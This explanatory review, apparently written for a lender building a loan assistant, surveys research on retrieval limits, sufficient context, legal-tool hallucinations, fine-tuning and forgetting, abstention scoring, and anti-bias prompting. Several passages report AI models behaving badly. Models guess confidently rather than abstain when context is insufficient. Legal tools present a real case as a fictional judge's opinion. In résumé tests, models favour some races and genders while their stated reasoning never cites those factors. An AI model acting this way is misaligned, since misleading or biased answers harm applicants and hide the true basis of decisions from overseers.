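Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They removed the language model and trained the vectors directly, with each pair of the $n$ documents as the correct result for one query. They increased $n$ until training could no longer get every query right. They took this as the best case for any embedding model, since a real one must also handle language.

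Extrapolation from small collections puts the breaking point at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. For 100 documents, the free vectors needed over 18 dimensions, far more than the theorem's lower bound of 4.

This depends heavily on the training objective. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different one, the sigmoid loss, and succeeded with close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. They suggest this may be because the best solutions under the sigmoid loss are exactly the vectors that separate relevant from irrelevant documents by a margin, which isn't true of the objective that Weller and colleagues used. The extrapolated breaking points are therefore weak evidence of what vectors of a given length can do.

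To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Each question has two matching profiles. These all come from the same group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair within it.

The task is simple enough for a child, but the embedding models struggled to reach a recall of 20% even when they returned 100 profiles. For a smaller version containing only the 46 profiles, *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reprints the original scores, which show single-vector models with a recall of 19% to 54% in the first two results.

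Longer vectors did better, which Weller and colleagues took as support for their theory. But *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that vectors with $2k + 1$ dimensions can separate any set of $k$ documents from the rest, however large the collection. LIMIT, where $k$ is 2, therefore needs only five dimensions, and the models had hundreds or thousands. This argument ignores the margin of separation, which can be minute in so few dimensions. Still, Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-profile version of LIMIT into 12 dimensions with free vectors, so vector length can't explain the models' failure on that version.

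### What limits the search in practice?

One possible reason embedding models score poorly on LIMIT is that the material is unfamiliar, since few ordinary documents are lists of unrelated likes. The two groups that tested this by further training got different results. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other attributes, and recall at 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a different model on part of LIMIT and tested it on the rest, and recall at 10 rose from 1% to 40%.

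The second result is partly inflated because the same 46 profiles supply the answers in training and in the test, so a model can gain by learning which profiles are ever correct. Picking ten of the 46 at random would give a recall of 22%. But training on another dataset of the same type gave 39%, so learning which profiles are correct can't be the whole explanation. The training also lowered the model's recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web search questions, from 63% to 38%.

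Wikum and colleagues tested more directly whether the document vectors or the query vectors were at fault. They froze the document vectors, then used the correct answers to calculate the best vector they could find for each query. If even that vector failed, the problem would be the document vectors. Across 20 datasets, the calculated vectors nearly always achieved a recall of 95% or more. The vectors that embedding models produced for the same queries rarely achieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

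So the embedding space usually contains a good position for the question, but the embedding model fails to put the question there. Fine-tuning mostly taught models to place the questions they were trained on. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding a relevant document takes some reasoning, the larger of two models reached a recall of 98% on training questions and 25% on new ones. However, most BRIGHT categories had fewer than 100 training questions, and Wikum and colleagues accept that a better training setup might narrow the gap. They also proved that for some artificial tasks, a small network could place every query perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network. Nobody knows whether real searches resemble those tasks.

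A larger collection also makes it more likely that irrelevant passages will outrank the right one. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher. Among 1,000 passages, the expected number that do is 0.1, so the right passage usually comes first. Among 100,000, the expected number is ten, which is enough to push the right passage out of the top five. S and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed a million web passages into a collection of scientific abstracts. Recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%, although the new passages had nothing to do with the questions. The lender can easily reduce the problem by leaving expired policies, press releases and unrelated products out of the index.

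*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for certain entities, and that simple tests can predict which ones. Average recall would hide these gaps, so it makes sense to test every loan product by name.

### Other ways to search

The standard keyword search method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, and *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced that result. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, while one leading embedding model's fell by 39%. The lender has reason to use keyword search for form numbers and product codes, and embeddings for applicants who write "wages" where the policy has "earned income".

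**Several vectors per document.** A multi-vector model keeps one vector for every token. It compares each token of the question with its best match in the document and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(q, D) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

A multi-vector model can match a single word like "quokkas" separately from the rest of the profile. The model that S and colleagues tested found 27% of the relevant LIMIT profiles in its first two results, and all of them after fine-tuning. Its recall at 100 on MS MARCO fell by only one point, from 83% to 82%. Using so many vectors takes more storage and computation, though newer software has reduced the difference.

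**Reranking.** A reranker reads the question and the document together, so the document doesn't have to be compressed into a vector in advance. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. Reading a large collection this way for each query would be far too slow, so a reranker normally reads only what the first search found. If that search puts the right passage in its top 50 for 95% of questions, and the reranker lifts it into the top five for 90% of those, the passage reaches the model for 85.5% of questions. Even a perfect reranker could raise that only to 95%, because the first search misses the passage for the other 5%.

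The simplest retrieval systems search only once. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, contrast these static systems with agentic ones, in which a language model directs the process. If the first results lack a definition, the model can search for it. It can also split a question about self-employed applicants with foreign income into two easier searches and combine the results, so that no single query vector has to pick out an unusual combination of documents. However, Weller and colleagues observe that agents tend to write very specific queries, some with five or more conditions, which are the kind most likely to need such combinations. Errors can also build up over repeated searches, because a bad first result can send the second search in the wrong direction.

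These alternatives make the dimension theorem less important to the lender. It could still matter for searches that must return large and arbitrary sets of documents. For a policy question with one or two relevant passages, the quality of the embedding model and the contents of the index are more likely causes of failure.

### When the passages are not enough

A passage can be on the right subject but not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

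The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so even an outdated policy can be sufficient. This makes the test usable on live questions, where nobody has the correct answer yet.

Joren and colleagues had a language model label whether questions came with sufficient context to answer them. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. It labeled 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining up to four facts, as lacking sufficient context, although each came with 20 passages. A system builder who saw only the final scores might have blamed the answering model for errors caused by information missing from the passages.

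Retrieval also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages let the models answer more questions. But when the context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. These were the leading models of 2024, and current ones may behave differently, so the lender should run the same comparison on its own assistant.

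Making the assistant decline whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. They already knew some answers, guessed on some yes-or-no questions, and worked out others from a partial clue. The value of $m$ in the accuracy formula can therefore be well above the model's accuracy with no passages at all.

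Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right to predict which answers were false. Withholding the riskiest answers raised accuracy among the remaining answers by 2–10%. The threshold for answering is adjustable, and a lender would set it high if a referral takes ten minutes but wrongly refusing an applicant leads to a complaint.

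Even with sufficient context, models in the same experiments gave wrong answers, and usually did so more often than they abstained. Some failed to combine several facts or to do the arithmetic. Better search would not have corrected these errors.

If its policy is short, the lender could probably skip the search and put all its documents into the prompt, as Gemini's perfect score on the 46 profiles suggests. The case for doing this is weaker with thousands of pages. Joren and colleagues found that extending the retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient context, but extending it further to 10,000 added almost nothing. They also cite earlier work in which models overlooked facts in the middle of long inputs.

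### When a passage contradicts the model's training

Nothing in $p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$ gives the context $c$ priority over the weights $\theta$, even if the prompt tells the model to rely only on the passages.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* why the problem is acute in law. A special rule often overrides a general one, but the training data may contain far more text about the general rule, and the model may follow that text even when the search has found the exception. The same problem can arise in lending. If most published guides average a self-employed applicant's income over two years but this lender uses three, the assistant might receive the right page and still average over two.

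The lender can test for this by editing a copy of the policy. If the lender changes the minimum income from £30,000 to £31,700, an applicant on £31,000 should go from meeting the rule to failing it. If the assistant still reports that the applicant meets the rule, it isn't using the passage properly. The new figure should be unusual, so that the model is unlikely to produce it from memory.

Passages can also contradict each other. One answer that Magesh and colleagues collected relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case that nobody had overturned, but that case described the old test, so the answer was wrong even though it agreed with its source. To help prevent this, the index needs dates and a record of what replaces what.

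### How well do professional tools do?

Legal research is a hard test for retrieval, and vendors had made strong promises about it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested its product, Lexis+ AI, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them in advance so that they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad, and checked the answers by hand.

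An answer counted as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly supported. Everything else, mainly refusals and answers without sources, counted as incomplete.

The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions because it searched only a library of practical guides, while Lexis+ AI drew on the publisher's full collection of cases and statutes.

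All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, though far more often than their advertising implied. They weren't necessarily more accurate overall, because a tool can also hallucinate less by refusing to answer or by leaving out its sources. The rates also depend on the mix of questions. About 35% concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law over time, and 11% contained a false premise, such as a mistaken claim about what a court had decided. Lawyers might ask fewer of these difficult questions in their ordinary work. The tests date from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, so the figures may not match the error rates of today's products.

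One exchange shows how the failures combine. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. They suggest that embedding similarity was the likely cause, since the case has a plaintiff called William Luther and its text often uses the word "judge". The language model then presented the case as a notable Wilgarten opinion, even though its own summary attributed the decision to a Judge Ellis. A third judge had actually written it, and hardly any later cases had cited it.

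A keyword search for "Wilgarten" would have correctly returned nothing. An embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however distant they are. If an applicant asks the lender about a hardship scheme that doesn't exist, the search will still return five passages, and the assistant needs a way to detect that none of them answers the question.

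## Does fine-tuning make answers more accurate, and how does it compare with retrieval?

The lender could train the assistant on its policy instead of searching the policy for every application. Suppose one training example pairs the question "Does part-time income count?" with the answer "Yes, after six months in the job." The example teaches a format (one short sentence), a style and a fact about this lender. It also teaches the model to answer such questions when it might otherwise have said that it didn't know. Training raises the probability of every token in the answer without separating these lessons, but some are much easier to learn than others, and some damage the model's performance elsewhere.

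### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make its other answers less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew, then fine-tuned it on various mixtures of known and unknown facts. They asked it each question many times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it got more questions wrong on a separate test.

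A simple formula fitted the test accuracy well, explaining 86% of its variation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the training set is unknown, the model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything.

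Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. That suits a lender that only wants to teach a format, but doesn't help one that wants to teach new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown examples without losing accuracy. But training only on facts that the model always got right gave a lower score (40.5%) than training on facts that it got right only some of the time (43.6%).

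Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the damage as forgetting. They ran their main experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with simple factual questions such as the capital of a state. They used three sets of facts:

- 8,000 known facts that appeared in training, to show whether the model had learned the question format;
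- 8,000 unknown facts that also appeared in training, to show whether it had learned anything new;
- a held-out set of known facts that never appeared in training, to show whether it kept what it already knew.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned only on facts the model already knew, held-out accuracy stayed stable, so the new facts caused the loss.

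They then tried training only part of the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

| What training changed | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
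| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All weights, without the new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all of the old ones. This might suit a lender that plans to supply its facts by retrieval.

### Self-distillation

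If the model does have to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalises it for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a frozen copy as the "teacher", and then continue training on known and unknown facts together. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

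The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second compares the two versions at each token position $j$ and averages over positions and training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \text{average of } \; \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\;\|\;\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\big)$$

The vector $z_j$ holds the model's raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the comparison focuses on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5.

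Self-distillation cut the loss in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well, ending within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that restrict the weights directly did much worse, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. LoRA was one of these methods, so the cheap form of fine-tuning that most organisations would choose doesn't prevent the forgetting.

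Fine-tuning on ordinary data harms accuracy less than fine-tuning on a set in which half the facts are new. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 2.6 points, while self-distillation raised it by 3.1 points. Self-distillation also did slightly better on a test of instruction-following. All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer that don't reason before answering, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain.

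### Why similar facts interfere

A model might forget facts because it runs out of room to store them, because it learns a general habit of answering regardless of which facts it has stored, or because new facts overwrite old ones that it represents in a similar way.

To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while training on the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, however many were added. If the cause were a shortage of capacity or a habit of answering, both kinds should have done similar harm.

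They also made names that were partly random. With 10,000 new facts of each type, forgetting rose in step with how closely the original model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two name pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One name piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
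| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains why. Let $k$ be the vector that represents a place and $\gamma_y$ the vector associated with an answer $y$. One training step that teaches the answer $a$ for a new place changes the score of $y$ for an old place by roughly

$$\eta\;\, \gamma_y^{\top}(\gamma_a - \bar{\gamma})\;\; k_{\text{new}}^{\top} k_{\text{old}}$$

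where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. If Bergadena is in Greece, the step raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" may overtake "Italy".

Kaplan and colleagues offer their account as qualitative, and the formula shouldn't be taken too literally. They derive from it that the risk of forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one. With the similarities in the table, 10,000 name-like places give about 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000, and a million random identifiers give about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000. The random identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. For random strings, the measured similarity must overstate the overlap that contributes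 to forgetting.

The invented names also share spelling with real ones, so the experiment can't fully separate similar meaning from similar wording. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that errors spread between tasks mainly through shared words in the questions. Training models on new facts from invented biographies weakened their attention to the person's name, so they relied more on the surrounding words.

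Dang and colleagues also found that training on one kind of fact, such as what people studied at university, did much more damage when every example was new than when some were already known. This held even when there were few new examples. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

Lending rules are probably prone to interference because they are so similar. A new income rule for contractors shares most of its words with the rule for employees and with other lenders' rules in the original training data. If the lender trains on new rules anyway, it should include similar rules that the assistant already gets right, then retest the assistant on the old rules.

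### Training only on what the model can recall

Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the model could once answer. Their results therefore leave open whether fine-tuning also encourages guesses about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, approached this problem by changing the training answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes the claims that the original model can't reliably reproduce:

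1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each training answer into separate claims.
2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model that is about to receive the training answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

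Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 such examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in its biographies after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

By these figures, unsupported claims fell by about 7,000, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by roughly 2,500. Most people who wanted a reliable biography would accept that exchange. However, the model mostly refused to write about people on whom the ordinary model made things up. The rise from 36.0% to 56.2% therefore comes partly from skipping the hard cases and doesn't show that the model wrote more accurately about the same person.

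The benchmark's main score, FActScore, makes the gain look larger still. It averages the share of supported claims over all 500 biographies and counts every refusal as 100% supported. On this score, the model rose from 34.1% to 76.4%. If $s$ is the average for the 248 biographies that it did write, then

$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248 \times s}{500} = 76.4$$

which gives $s = 52.4$. About half of the claims in a typical biography still lacked support. A model that refused all 500 requests would score 100%.

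Another experiment supports the idea that unknown claims encourage guessing. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only which factual claims remained in the other answers. With only known claims, the model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims had support. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and support fell to 39.5%. With only unknown claims, it refused 4, and support was 39.1%. The examples of refusal seem to have had little effect when the other answers contained unknown claims. The versions also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

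Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse prompts it could answer, 30 of 541 on a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. A lender that can't tolerate many refusals might prefer a gentler filter such as UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, an earlier method that removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. When Becker and colleagues tested it, support rose to 45.1%, with only 3 refusals and 5,043 supported claims, almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning.

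### The incentive to guess

Scoring rules that reward guessing work against better training examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces some wrong answers to the original training. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model tested straight after that training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

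A model could still learn to say "I don't know", but most tests don't reward it for doing so. If only correct answers earn a point, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average whenever the search fails.

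They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering and would do better to abstain.

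Developers can use the same rule as a training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed reward sets one level of caution for every question, and the lender may want more caution for a loan refusal than for a question about opening hours.

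Training one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The training algorithm has the model try each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, and each right answer earns 1 point. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, which is 1.5 below the average. With a target of 90%, it loses 9 points, which is 7.5 below the average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into −1.73, which removes the difference between the targets.

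He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have destabilised training. The target then had a real effect on their model, which was based on Qwen3-4B. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

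Abstention training worked badly for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, a larger version of the model with 30 billion parameters fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 points, where 45 would mean that every answer was wrong. This model was right 8% of the time when it had to answer everything, so it should have declined nearly all of the questions. Training can teach a model to decline questions when it is uncertain, but only if the model has some signal that it is likely to be wrong. The lender should therefore not expect abstention training to catch every invented policy detail.

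An assistant should sometimes ask for clarification before answering, for example when an applicant with two loans asks about "the repayment date". In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), He, Popa and Danilevsky used LoRA to train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 3,500 conversations, some of which needed clarification. It decided correctly whether to ask in 96.6% of test cases. The same model scored 64.8% when it was only prompted, and GPT-4o, the best prompted model, scored 79.4%. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on 93% of the ambiguous questions, but also on about half of the questions that only looked ambiguous. The small model's training set included many questions of this second kind, and without them its accuracy on such questions fell sharply. The test came from the same dataset as the training, which favours the fine-tuned model, although a related model kept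 its lead on banking and telecoms questions from outside that dataset.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, seem to show fine-tuning beating retrieval even for new facts. They took three open models trained before 2024 and wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of that year. Each question had four options and required combining several facts. Mistral-7B did as follows:

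| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% |
| Further training on the articles | 32.0% |
| Retrieval from the articles | 65.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81.3% |

The other two models gave the same ranking. But the fine-tuned model had been trained on questions about the same events as the test. Yang and colleagues cut the articles into short pieces and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every piece. They trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The test questions were new, but the training questions often covered the same few sentences, so the training data may have included the answers.

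The scoring also differed. The fine-tuned model chose its answer through a separate classifier trained for this task, while the retrieval system had to give the highest probability to the letter of the correct option. A classifier can learn the question writers' habits, such as making the correct option longer or more specific, and score well without using any information about the event.

Yang and colleagues' training method also gives reason to doubt that the 81.3% measures knowledge of the events. They applied LoRA to only part of the attention layers, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training the attention layers taught the model just 1% of the new facts. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't proof, but it could explain why further training on the articles helped so little. It also suggests that the supervised model's success may have another source. A fairer test would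 keep some events out of the practice questions. The lender's model will usually face questions it hasn't practised, since the lender can't write practice questions about every clause an applicant might raise.

Another comparison is more favourable to retrieval. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Llama 2 the contents of 117 recent news articles. Further training on the articles helped only modestly. Training on many reworded versions of each article helped much more, which suggests that a model needs to be trained on a fact in several forms before it can use it. Retrieving one whole article worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article, but splitting the articles into pieces made retrieval noticeably worse. Retrieval also often harmed performance on unrelated tests more than training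 did, perhaps because it added an irrelevant article to the prompt.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, with 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025 and 10,000 test questions. The original Qwen3-8B answered 6.8% of the English questions correctly. Full fine-tuning raised this to 26.9%, LoRA to 21.4%, and the best retrieval system, which used a reranker, to 39.5%. That retrieval system also beat full fine-tuning with a larger model and with Chinese questions, by 8 to 14 points across the four comparisons.

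Xu and colleagues' own method, RING, is designed to do the retrieval inside the model. It adds a second set of feed-forward layers to memorise the documents and leaves the original layers unchanged. Given a question, the model writes out the relevant passage from memory, then answers from it. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reproducing the right passage as well as for giving the right answer. The documents behind the test questions were left out of the question-answering stages of training, so RING couldn't practise the answers beforehand, as Yang and colleagues' model could.

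RING scored 35.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, below the best retrieval system. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it outscored the best retrieval system in English, by 41.2% to 38.3%, and scored slightly lower in Chinese. It was also much faster, with the smaller version beginning its reply after 0.4 seconds, against about 4 seconds for the best retrieval system. Memorising documents can therefore compete with searching for them, but RING required far more than ordinary fine-tuning, and every method got most of the questions wrong.

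Fine-tuned models are also harder to update than retrieval systems. As Xu and colleagues added documents in batches, from 20,000 to 100,000, the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%, while RING's stayed above 30%. But RING still needs more training for each update, while a retrieval system only needs someone to replace the page. RING also generates its passages from memory, and Xu and colleagues warn that the model may paraphrase or distort them. A refused applicant who wants to see the rule is therefore better served by the page itself.

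Turkey's central bank tried both fine-tuning and retrieval for drafting replies to emails about its statistics. Staff who didn't know which system had written each draft rated the retrieval system slightly higher for truthfulness, at 3.47 out of 5 against 3.28 for LoRA fine-tuning, and for style, at 4.07 against 3.93. The bank concluded that fine-tuning is useful for tone and retrieval for substance, which is a common rule of thumb, but the style ratings don't support the part about tone. A simple explanation is that the retrieval system searched past staff replies, so its prompts contained examples of the bank's tone along with the facts.

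## Can instructions or edits to internal representations stop biased decisions?

The simplest way to get the loan assistant to treat Emily and Aisha alike is to tell it to, and in 2023 that seemed to work. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then varied the race and gender of the person in each. When they added a sentence forbidding the model to let race or gender influence its decision, the differences between groups nearly disappeared. Another team got a similar result with real résumés, changing only the names.

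In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the résumé test on seven newer models. With anti-bias instructions in the prompt, each model recommended Black and White applicants for interview at average rates within 2 percentage points of each other. GPT-4o still favoured women by 3.8 points, but the instructions appeared to be enough to address racial bias. They then made the prompts more like those an employer would write.

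### Realistic details bring the gap back

They used 120 real résumés from information technology workers, minus nine very long ones, and gave each résumé names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the employer should interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
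- the stern warning from the 2023 research, which forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups;
- advice to look for hidden assumptions and for job requirements that might exclude protected groups without good reason;
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which warned that favouring a group replaces one bias with another.

The new prompts added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2.0 to 11.6 points. The gap was 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o. All four models favoured Black applicants over White ones, and also women over men, though usually by less.

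No instruction was reliably the best. The stern warning held Mistral's racial gap to 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for the other three instructions. But with Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, twice as large as the gap with the advice about hidden assumptions.

The simple test may have hidden some of the bias because the models accepted nearly everyone. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test and 40% with Meta's details. Suppose a name adds 0.3 to the logarithm of an applicant's odds of getting an interview. An applicant with a 90% chance then rises to 92.4%, while one with a 50% chance rises to 57.4%, a gain about three times as large.

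This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's racial gap in log-odds also grew, from 0.17 to 0.49 by a rough calculation from the average acceptance rates. The company details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as exposing it.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer appeared to help only when the acceptance standard was lenient. When the prompt included Meta's details, reasoning first almost eliminated Gemini's racial gap, but it also raised the acceptance rate from 49% to 87%. When Karvonen and Marks then told it to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, acceptance fell to 47% and the gap returned, at about 7 points. A lender that tests its assistant on applications that nearly all deserve approval could similarly wrongly conclude that its instructions work.

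When Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from the text from Meta's careers page, the gaps stayed about the same, which suggests that this language was not the main cause. They also found bias in the same direction with culture descriptions from General Motors and Palantir.

The models also showed the bias when Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model, both favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points.

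Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason for its decision. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. It accepted one candidate as "Tamika Williams", saying that her skills from military work would transfer, but rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", partly for a lack of modern technology experience.

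### Which way does the bias run?

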